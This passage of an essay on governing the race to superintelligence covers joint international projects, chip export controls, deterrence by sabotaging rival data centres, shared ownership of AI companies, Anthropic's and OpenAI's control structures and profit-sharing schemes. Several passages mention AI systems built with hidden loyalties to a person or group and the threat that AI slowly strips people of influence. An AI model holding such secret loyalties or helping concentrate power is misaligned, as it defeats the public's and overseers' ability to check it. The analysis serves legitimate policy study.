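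Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up, and knew that President Truman would not give up American bombs either. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little need to compromise. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to attack.

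MacAskill's project would not need its rivals' consent to start, which makes it easier to set up than Baruch's authority. The order of the steps would still be a problem, because countries outside the project would have to stop training frontier models at once in exchange for promises they might be unable to enforce after it built superintelligence. Zaidi and Dafoe report that a physicist advising the Soviet delegation in 1946 expected any international authority to be American in practice. Officials in China or India could reasonably fear the same about a project in which the United States had 52% of the votes.

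### Which countries should have votes

MacAskill and Hadshar give three reasons for preferring a coalition of democracies to a project that every country governs. The least controversial, and probably the strongest, is their belief that the United States would never give up so much power, and that pushing it to do so might lead it to build AGI alone.

Their next reason is moral diversity. They want people with different values to share control, so that at least some of them are thoughtful and they have to compromise. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people by 10⁸, while going from hundreds of millions to the whole world multiplies it by only about ten. But counting in multiples of ten understates the importance of the second step. Without it, roughly nine-tenths of humanity would be left out, and whole religions and political traditions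 could have almost no voice.

MacAskill and Hadshar also worry that a global democracy could become authoritarian. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of their country being run by the military or a strong leader. Among eight countries likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31%. The survey appears to be Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which reports a median of 31% across the 24 countries, with a range from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. MacAskill and Hadshar do not explain how they got 64%. They may have weighted countries by population, which would give a lot of influence to India and to Indonesia, where the figure was 77%.

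Either way, the figures are weak evidence about how a global AGI project would behave, because the survey asked people about governing their own countries, while governments would cast the project's votes. When Pew also asked how to improve democracy, no more than 1% of people in any country suggested replacing it with a nondemocratic system, so many who like the idea of a strong leader may not be very committed to it.

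Supporters of a United Nations project can object that the consent of nine governments is not enough for a body that might govern everyone. MacAskill, of Forethought, calls his own founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", and accepts that a UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, which would reduce the risk of racing or war. He prefers the smaller group because he thinks it is more feasible, makes fewer concessions to authoritarian states and avoids stalemate in the Security Council. The United States kept the UN out of the Intelsat talks for similar reasons, fearing Soviet delays and expecting poorer countries to demand one vote each.

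Equal votes also have problems. MacAskill and Hadshar calculate that with one vote per country, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. One vote per person would reward whichever country increased its population fastest, perhaps by creating digital citizens. They therefore want to weight votes by country and then fix the weights, though they admit that fixed weights could become very unfair as populations changed. Their argument justifies giving the United States more votes than New Zealand, but not 52% of the total, which is a concession to American power.

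Excluded governments could also resist by stealing the model weights, building their own systems with less care or attacking the data centres. For this reason, MacAskill and Hadshar want outsiders to receive large benefits and credible guarantees of sovereignty, but they would still give authoritarian states little formal power. The guarantees would be more credible if outsiders also had some control, such as over some of the chips, but MacAskill's plan gives the kill switches and the keys only to founders.

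### Would shared control prevent a dictatorship?

MacAskill and Hadshar use a very simple model to show why several governments might be safer than one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy has authoritarian ambitions. If *n* leaders would have to cooperate to seize the project, the chance that all of them want to is 0.2ⁿ, which is 20% for one leader and 0.16% for four.

This works only if the leaders' ambitions are independent. If there were also a 5% chance that an event such as a war or a wave of extremist parties would turn all the governments authoritarian together, the total risk would stay above 5% however many countries joined. Ebenezer Dukakis, a commenter on the note, similarly objects that voters often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home, so one movement could win power in several member countries and leave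 the world with a single point of failure.

The number *n* also depends on the decision. Unlocking the weights would take six founders, but the American government could make ordinary decisions alone, and half of the data centres would be on its territory. Once the members had unlocked a model to run it there, American forces might be able to seize a working copy. To stop this, the other founders would have to notice in time and use their kill switches, which the United States might never agree to let them have.

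Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging Western developers into a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Competing developers have the expertise to expose each other's misconduct, including secret loyalties. They also have to sell their best systems to stay in business, which gives everyone else access to advanced AI. A single project could adopt rules that had the same effects, but it could later abandon them without losing customers to a rival.

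That comparison mostly assumes a project close to the US government, but a treaty project would be more independent. Joint control by several governments probably protects better against an ambitious head of state than competition among American companies, which all answer to one president who might take control of every one of them. Competing companies protect better against abuses hidden inside a project, because more experts outside it could discover them.

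The case for a joint project therefore depends on how far ahead the leading developer would get. If one company or country would leave everyone else behind, it is much safer for several governments to control its AI than for one person to. If several developers would stay close together, merging them removes the check they place on each other. MacAskill tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but one of his main doubts is that well-regulated private companies might concentrate power less.

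A joint project with a narrower role could preserve some competition. Forethought suggests one version of a centralised project that would do only the initial training and safety testing. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Those companies could look for secret loyalties and would have a reason to serve the public widely, but only the project would have the strongest model.

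## One country or alliance in the lead, with rivals deterred

A country that is already ahead can try to stay there without other governments' cooperation, whereas a halt needs almost every capable government to cooperate and a joint project needs several. The case for doing so rests on the assumption that somebody will build superintelligence. If so, people who live under elections, courts and a free press have some means of removing a leader who misuses it, which people in a one-party state mostly lack. Like a joint project, a democracy with a comfortable lead could slow down when necessary without being overtaken. It could also use its lead to bargain, offering other countries a share of the benefits if they accepted limits on their own projects.

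Amodei made a well-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure its supply chain, build quickly and keep chips away from its adversaries. The entente would gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with every country that supported it, until even its opponents did better by joining than by competing. He has in mind AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, a definition he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote his view that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can help to build better AI. His company, Anthropic, takes a similar position in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, which urges democracies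 not to squander their large lead in compute. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

The same reasoning applies in Beijing. The State Council's 2017 AI plan treats AI as a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition, and aims for China to lead the world by 2030. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China's programmes concentrate on using AI in factories, hospitals and government, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, though its military and security agencies want it too. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual contest, with no sudden moment of defeat. If they came to expect a sudden defeat, they would have as much reason as the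 Americans to want their country to reach superintelligence first. American elections would not reassure them, since Chinese citizens cannot vote in those elections.

### Chip export controls

Chips are the easiest AI input for the United States and its allies to withhold. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export office, decides who may buy them. The table lists its main 2026 decisions, drawn from its notices and a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

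| Date | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| January | BIS considers sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips case by case, and presumes that it will refuse anything stronger |
| May | BIS confirms that companies with Chinese headquarters or parents need a licence even for their offices and data centres abroad |
| July | The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms, with more exemptions from licensing |
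| November | Exporters need a licence for chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies |
| November | Exporters need a licence for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, except for some sales to American companies |
| November | BIS repeals most of the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system, including its export category for model weights |

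The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets strict conditions for selling H200s to China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, American customers get priority, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Oddly, under this January rule BIS may approve an H200 for a Chinese company's data centre in China, but presumes that it will refuse the same chip for that company's data centre in another country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates the licence requirement for these foreign branches to November 2023.

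Until November, a Chinese company could get around this by renting chips. The new rule covers any data centre, or group of linked data centres, that provides such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the efficiency that the MIRI draft treaty assumes, that many chips would take about 15 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and about four years to perform 10²⁶. Chinese developers can therefore still rent enough chips for experiments and smaller models, but not enough in one place to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Operators who already exceed the limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or cut off these customers.

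Some of the best evidence that the controls matter comes from the companies they target. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, saying in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. He also said Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. China cannot easily make up the shortage at home. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* cites an analysis that put Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, falling to 2% in 2027.

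But many restricted chips have reached China anyway. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates, according to AIAIAI.FYI, that the total exceeds 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, or about a million H100s if each draws 1.4 kilowatts with its server and cooling. Chinese developers also train their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation, and their best models remain only months behind the American ones.

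Amodei told Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk newsletter, that DeepSeek's success made export controls even more important. That success could equally be evidence that a shortage of chips pushes engineers to find more efficient methods. Nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built with all the chips they wanted, and Brookings notes that they also have less money to spend. The controls have probably made Chinese developers run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. There is little sign that the controls have produced a lead of years, which a country would need if it hoped to stop and negotiate.

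### Security, contracts and nationalisation

A lead in chips is worth little if a rival can copy the finished model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including researchers at the leading companies and former intelligence officers. It concludes that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier developer, and argues that the United States has no real lead until those companies are secure. Much of the evidence is anonymous and some is redacted, but the scenario the report describes is plausible. An American company gets close to superintelligence, and China steals what it needs, quietly sabotages the company's remaining work and has its own developers finish building the system.

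Companies have little incentive to improve security, because the money and time they spend on it help competitors who spend less. Harris and Harris therefore describe how a government-backed project might work. It would need a new data centre with security built in from the start, non-Chinese components where possible, carefully vetted staff, and intelligence operations to disrupt rival projects. Moving the supply chain home would take years. A congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, had already recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI in 2024.

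The US government's involvement could range from contracts, the lightest option, to partial or full nationalisation. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded four AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. It can attach security conditions to such contracts, but a company can turn them down and keep selling to everyone else. With partial nationalisation, the government would buy shares in a company or obtain a veto over certain decisions, such as releasing a model or selling it abroad. It took a stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Under full nationalisation, it would own the weights and data centres and employ the researchers, much as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it a monopoly on bomb materials.

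A president would probably need Congress's approval for the last of these. When Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within eight weeks that he had no authority to do so. A contract doesn't require a vote in Congress, so a president who wanted to gain influence over a developer with little public debate would start with one.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

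A US Manhattan Project would also alarm every government outside it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang oppose one because they think rivals would attack it before it succeeded. They argue that a state facing a rival's superintelligence has reason to fear for its survival, because the rival might use the system to dominate it or might lose control of the system. Either way, the threatened state would rather sabotage the project than wait. If every power knows this, none dares to try for sole dominance, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

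The sabotage would escalate in steps, to give the other side chances to back down. A state could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but it works differently. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first expects a devastating reply, whereas under MAIM a rival would strike first, to stop the AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until governments could rely on inspections. In the meantime, states would tell each other what they would attack, build data centres away from cities, and avoid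 fortifying them so heavily that a rival panicked.

Hendrycks and colleagues combine this threat with export controls and efforts to keep the United States competitive. They want the country to stay ahead of its rivals, or at least level with them, but not to gain a decisive lead, which could make rivals feel they have to attack.

### Seeing the bid in time

Jason Ross Arnold objects in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its researchers have discovered. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its improvements came from better algorithms. Intelligence agencies would have to follow many laboratories at once, and a breakthrough might come faster than they could confirm it. They could also raise a false alarm. If China stockpiled chips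 for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack.

David Abecassis adds, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, that fully automated research is a very late red line. A state could also approach it in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect without inspections.

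Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, recursive self-improvement by AI would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't defined "sufficiently", and nobody has tested the threat.

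Deterrence works better against attacks on a power grid, where a blackout is obvious to everyone, than against research that gradually becomes more automated. Even with one company's cooperation, METR's evaluators could give only a wide range for how much its progress had sped up. A foreign spy agency would have to make a harder judgement from stolen documents, and its government would rely on it to decide whether to bomb a rival.

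### Making the threat credible

Mazarr, a strategist at the policy research organisation RAND, doubts that either country could carry out the threat, because he thinks neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Smaller attacks might invite retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a serious cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of a nuclear response.

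Sabotage might also achieve too little. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11% of a developer's chips, a 100-day training run would take about 112 days. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept going. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well try.

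Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to continue. Protecting data centres and staff would take money and time away from research. A government that accepted this burden and refused to talk would also reveal its intentions, so others could prepare. They add that the largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, and that powerful states could block the chip supply for months or years. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a project, but it is a weaker claim than the original one, that no power would dare to try.

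### Limiting escalation

If sabotage only causes delays, a state that wants to stop its rival has to threaten something worse. Abecassis expects this to push governments towards attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which carry a much higher risk of war. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and Arnold worries about a spiral in which each side thinks the other is about to attack and tries to strike first.

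Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race itself. They argue that governments would fear a rival's superintelligence even if nobody had written about MAIM, and that agreed steps would be safer than improvised ones. They are right about the fear, but a leader who has publicly promised to attack a certain kind of project will find it harder to do nothing when the evidence is ambiguous.

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite policy. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would spread out and protect its data centres so that a surprise attack could not succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over winning the race. Mazarr's plan depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that nobody gains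 a sudden monopoly. If it arrived quickly, rivals would fear a well-protected data centre most. Abecassis would instead draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them, because inspectors can count chips. Deterrence would then be close to a way of enforcing a halt.

### The effect on power at home and abroad

A democracy that wins the race to superintelligence might not stay a democracy, though supporters of a democratic lead assume it will. Its AI could replace many of the soldiers and officials who might refuse a president's unlawful orders. The secrecy that keeps out Chinese spies would also keep out journalists, most legislators and the outside engineers who might notice that the AI was secretly loyal to a particular person or group. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, concludes that racing for superintelligence would undermine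 liberal democracy as well as raise the risk of war.

Harris and Harris want controls like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. That chain of command is a poor model, because an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. A real check would require someone outside the president's control, such as a court or a committee of Congress, to hold a key that the system could not run without. MAIM might stop one country from dominating another, but a president could still use AI against domestic opponents if the system were too weak to alarm Beijing.

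An American-led alliance also need not consist of democracies. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased export terms for the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. Four months later it imposed licence requirements on Brazil and Indonesia, both of which hold competitive elections, because it worried that chips sent there would end up in China. These decisions may make sense as trade or security policy, but they don't reward democracy.

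Countries that fall behind might act before they see how the leader behaves. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. Wildeford and Delaney observe that accepting MAIM would mean giving up a chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. The Chinese Communist Party has an obvious reason to prevent such a change, which gives it some reason to act while it still can.

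Amodei's offer of shared benefits is meant to make such an attack unnecessary, but it has the same commitment problem as the Intelsat plan, and that problem gets worse as the lead grows. A leader that wants a bargain should therefore make it early, while its allies can still withhold chipmaking machines and its rivals can still do it serious harm.

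## Private companies with worldwide owners and shared profits

A country that promises to share the gains from superintelligence can break its promise once it has won the race to build it. If people abroad already owned shares in the companies building it, they would have a legal claim to some of those gains before anyone knew who would win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests leaving development to private companies and letting people and governments worldwide invest in them.

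- Companies encourage wide ownership, including by foreign individuals and governments.
- Companies and governments reduce the risk that a state will seize the companies or their profits.
- Companies strengthen their own governance, for example by giving boards more resources to oversee managers.
- Governments set rules for responsible development, and may form partnerships with the companies.
- Countries add international agreements as far as these are desirable and feasible.

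Much of this model already exists, since Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded when Bostrom wrote and Anthropic joined them in November 2026. He therefore offers it partly as a reason not to nationalise AI companies. He intends it mainly for the years before full superintelligence, which he expects to require forms of government that nobody can yet describe in detail.

### One company or several

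In the one-company version, the host government would help a single "AGI Corp" get far ahead. The government could subsidise the company, let it buy its competitors and restrict their access to chips. Anyone in the world could buy basic shares with one vote each. Shares with 10 or 1,000 votes might go only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, and no country could own more than perhaps 20% of the company. With no competitor close behind, AGI Corp could pause to work on safety.

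With several companies, competition would pass more of the gains to customers through lower prices, and investors could buy shares in all of them. But each company would find it harder to stop development. Bostrom doesn't favor either version. A single company looks worse as a check on power, because it would owe its monopoly to the government that is supposed to respect its independence.

### Why use property law?

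Courts, investors and governments already know how to deal with shareholders' rights, and Bostrom thinks these established practices may be more reliable than rules invented for AGI. Wide ownership would also give powerful people a personal reason to defend the company. Multinationals sometimes protect a project in an unstable country by taking on prominent local families as co-investors, and he hopes that senators, generals and foreign elites with AGI shares would similarly resist a seizure of the company. Rival governments could buy a stake too, which might make them slightly less eager to race or to sabotage the project.

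He compares the model with three kinds of government project:

- A national "Manhattan Project" would need huge public funding and, if it were American, would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. Even its own citizens might have little control. Harry Truman did not know about the original Manhattan Project when he was vice president.
- A "CERN for AGI" would share control more fairly, but governments would have to design and fund it, and it would be hard to keep secrets with staff from all over the world.
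- An "Intelsat for AGI" would come closest to Bostrom's model, because its members would invest money and earn a return. It would still need a slow treaty negotiation, and private investors would have little or no part in it.

Shareholding can start without any of these negotiations. Bostrom concedes that an Intelsat-style project, as an official collaboration between governments, would have more legitimacy and might spare foreign members American tax on their profits. None of these models would stop a rival country from building its own AGI.

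### Votes in proportion to wealth

People without savings cannot buy shares, but Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership is still less unequal than ownership through an American government project would be. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He puts worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. An American government project would score 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because everyone else would have nothing. Taxes on the companies would spread the benefits further.

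Open investment would spread profits more widely around the world than the American project, but it would spread control less widely, judging by how few people could win a vote. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and shares are probably more concentrated than wealth in general. With one vote per share, about 1% of humanity could therefore outvote everyone else. In the American project, a majority would be half of America's 4.2% of the world population, or 2.1% of humanity.

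Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them. Fund managers already vote on behalf of many small investors. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500. Bostrom compares fund managers to elected representatives, but savers can't vote them out and can at best move their money.

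Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, objects that the model would reward executives and early investors for making the world more dangerous. Bostrom responds that it might be bad to punish people financially for following incentives that society accepted at the time. He thinks moral criticism is more appropriate, and would accept higher taxes as long as they stayed well below 100%.

### Could a government take it all back?

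AGI companies would be tempting to seize because they might make enormous profits, employ few people and get the blame for mass unemployment. Bostrom suggests discouraging seizure with public pledges, treaties, foreign holding companies and data centres in several countries. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys to American data centres, which would stop running if enough of those governments withheld their keys.

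These protections would make it harder to keep model weights secure, since thieves could steal them from more places. They also would not remove the government's leverage. Bostrom wants the host government to be able to block unsafe products and halt development, and a president could use the same powers to demand favours from a company without taking any of its shares.

Some critics doubt that the United States could credibly promise to leave such a company alone, and note that China restricts foreign investment. Bostrom replies that these objections concern whether governments will adopt the model, not whether it is a good one. He adds that demand for American government bonds shows investors still trust the country to keep its commitments. The bond market is weak evidence, because a government would gain far more from seizing superintelligence than from defaulting on a loan. Wealthy shareholders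 could object to a seizure, but a president would have less reason to listen to them if the army no longer needed soldiers.

### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Owning part of an AI company does not necessarily give an investor a say in how it operates. The table compares who controls two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. It draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its initial public offering, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed.

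| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven, and the founders normally decide the other three | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them |
| Who decides other shareholder matters | The seven founders have 50.1% of the votes, and holders of ordinary shares divide the rest | The Foundation can veto a sale of the company, a change of mission or most new shares that carry a vote on directors |
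| Who owns the company | The founders own roughly 10%, and partners including Amazon and Google own non-voting shares | In October 2025 the Foundation owned 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47% |

Anthropic's founders control their votes through a single share that pays no dividends and that new shares cannot dilute. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning in the filing that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Even a foreign government that bought every share on the market could not elect a director. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the votes. If the founders cannot reach a majority, their share follows the ordinary shareholders'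 vote. It expires after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the arrangement.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trust's power is separate. The trust chooses most of the directors but has no authority over strategy or daily management. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic created the trust in 2023, but trust-appointed directors first became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Anthropic announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. By October, one of the four board seats the trust fills was empty, so its appointees held only three of the six filled seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), the chief executive could break ties under the rules in force before the IPO, and the agreement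 that governs the trust is not public.

The founders and employees can also limit the trust's choice of directors. One of the four directors the trust chooses holds a "designated" seat. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), if the trust wants to fill that seat, or to remove its holder without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and let employees vote. If employees sided with the founders, the trust could freely choose only three of the seven directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left.

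OpenAI's nonprofit has more power on paper. OpenAI at first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After negotiations with Delaware and California, the nonprofit kept control. It alone can appoint the company's directors, although Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against the restructuring, points out that others can also remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the nonprofit can stop a model's release.

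In practice, the nonprofit's board supervises a company board with nearly the same members. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors at the time of the restructuring, seven of whom also sat on the company's board. The exception, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee and has testified that it twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. OpenAI agreed that within a year a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board, but it had not named one by September 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

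Concentrated control prevents investors from forcing a company to release a dangerous model for profit, and it prevents a rival government from buying its way onto the board. Bostrom also allows for founders' shares with extra votes. But when a small group has control, other investors get the profits without the influence, which weakens his argument that buying shares gives rival powers a say in how AGI develops. At Anthropic, the most important decisions would depend on seven founders and the directors that up to five trustees choose.

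### Sharing the profits

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues propose that companies make a binding commitment in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profit. The commitment would cost a company almost nothing unless it became far richer than any company today. In their example, a company would give away none of its profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the portion between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the portion between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

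World output is roughly $125 trillion a year. A company with a profit of $5 trillion, or 4% of output, would owe 1% of $1.125 trillion plus 20% of $3.75 trillion, or about $761 billion. Divided equally among 8.3 billion people, this would be $92 each.

The best time for companies to sign a windfall clause is before anyone knows which of them will win, when the promise costs each of them little. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their money, with the rest going to its nonprofit. It removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring, after it had become one of the most valuable private companies in the world, and the nonprofit received a large stake in exchange. A windfall clause would therefore need someone outside the company with the power to enforce it.

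Both companies have also set aside shares for charity. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put about 5% of its stock into its own Public Benefit Fund. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to health and AI safety, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI reaches new agreement with Microsoft to change its corporate structure* (2025). Its holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, but it made only about $41 million in grants that year (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). The boards of the fund and the foundation decide who benefits, and the public has no right to any of the money.

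Public wealth funds can give people a stronger claim. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend. A government could build a similar fund from shares in AI companies, which it could buy or take as tax. In 2025, the United States adopted a small scheme of this kind that puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born between 2025 and 2028. The money goes into funds that track American shares. In February 2025, President Trump also ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund.

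Taxes can share companies' profits with people who own no shares. In October 2025, Senator Sanders's staff on the Senate health and labour committee proposed a "robot tax" on companies that replace workers. That month, Anthropic included a tax on the output of AI models among several ideas for discussion. Taxing profits is less likely to discourage useful automation than taxing robots or model output, but companies can move profits to countries with low tax rates. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15% to prevent this, then in January 2026 exempted American multinationals from two of its main provisions.

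Most AI profits would be taxable in the United States under current arrangements. A worker in the Philippines who lost a call-centre job to an American model would have no claim on that revenue unless Congress chose to send some of it abroad.

### What it would take to pay everyone $40,000

Bostrom and colleagues calculated that 5% of a much larger world economy could pay everyone $40,000 a year. For 8.3 billion people, this would cost $332 trillion a year, so world output would have to be $6,640 trillion, about 53 times what it is now. Today, 5% of output would pay each person about $750 a year.

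At 3.5% annual growth, the economy would take about 115 years to become that large. At 30%, it would take about 15 years, and if output doubled every year, it would take less than six. These figures assume a constant population and constant prices. More people, or digital minds with a right to the payment, would reduce each share, and the price of scarce things such as land in popular cities could rise with everyone's income.

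The windfall clause could raise the money, but only from an extremely dominant company. A single company would owe 5% of world output if its profits were about 16.4% of world output. If four companies split the same profits equally, they would owe only about 2.5% in total, because more of their profits would fall into the lower brackets. A tax on the whole industry would avoid this problem.

An economy of that size would produce an average of $800,000 per person. The payment could end poverty and still leave 95% of output for others to divide. Whoever controlled most of that remainder could outspend everyone else on lobbying, media and security.

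### Would income protect people's influence?

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose their influence without a coup or a rebellion by machines. Companies and government agencies each replace workers because AI is cheaper and better. Wages shrink, so businesses give less weight to what ordinary people want to buy. Governments that come to depend on AI companies for revenue likewise give less weight to what voters need.

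The changes reinforce one another. AI companies use their wealth to influence laws, and those laws make it easier to automate more work. AI systems also produce more of the news, entertainment and companionship that shape people's opinions, so fewer people may object. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if nobody intended it and no single AI system tried to take power. Anyone who refused to automate would risk losing out to a competitor.

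Some states that live on oil revenue can already buy public support with subsidies and jobs while giving citizens little say, because they depend less on taxes. People who lived on a $40,000 payment could be in a similar position. They would have no work to withhold, and a government could stop payments to silence critics.

One reply is that many people who don't work have political power today. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. But pensioners' countries still need their children's work and taxes, and a government that cancelled elections would have to deal with those children too.

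Norway is a better counterexample. It became rich from oil and stayed a democracy, probably because it had strong courts, parties and unions before it found oil. This suggests that political institutions can survive a windfall if they are already strong. But Norway still needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so its experience cannot show whether the same institutions would survive in a state that didn't need them.

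AI might help people defend their interests. Everyone could have an adviser that read every bill, explained who would gain from it and helped them organise against it. This would make it much harder for a government to take away rights unnoticed, provided the advisers served their users rather than the companies that made them. But if the police and the army were automated, knowing about a threat would not give people the means to resist it.

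Owning shares protects people better than receiving government payments, because shareholders can sue if their shares are confiscated, while voters usually cannot sue over benefit cuts. Voting shares would be better still, but Anthropic's ordinary shareholders and most of OpenAI's investors have little control to pass on. All of these legal claims depend on courts and officials who will enforce them against the most powerful people. Workers and voters can best insist on such guarantees while governments still need their labour and taxes.

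## Many developers, with wide access to the strongest systems

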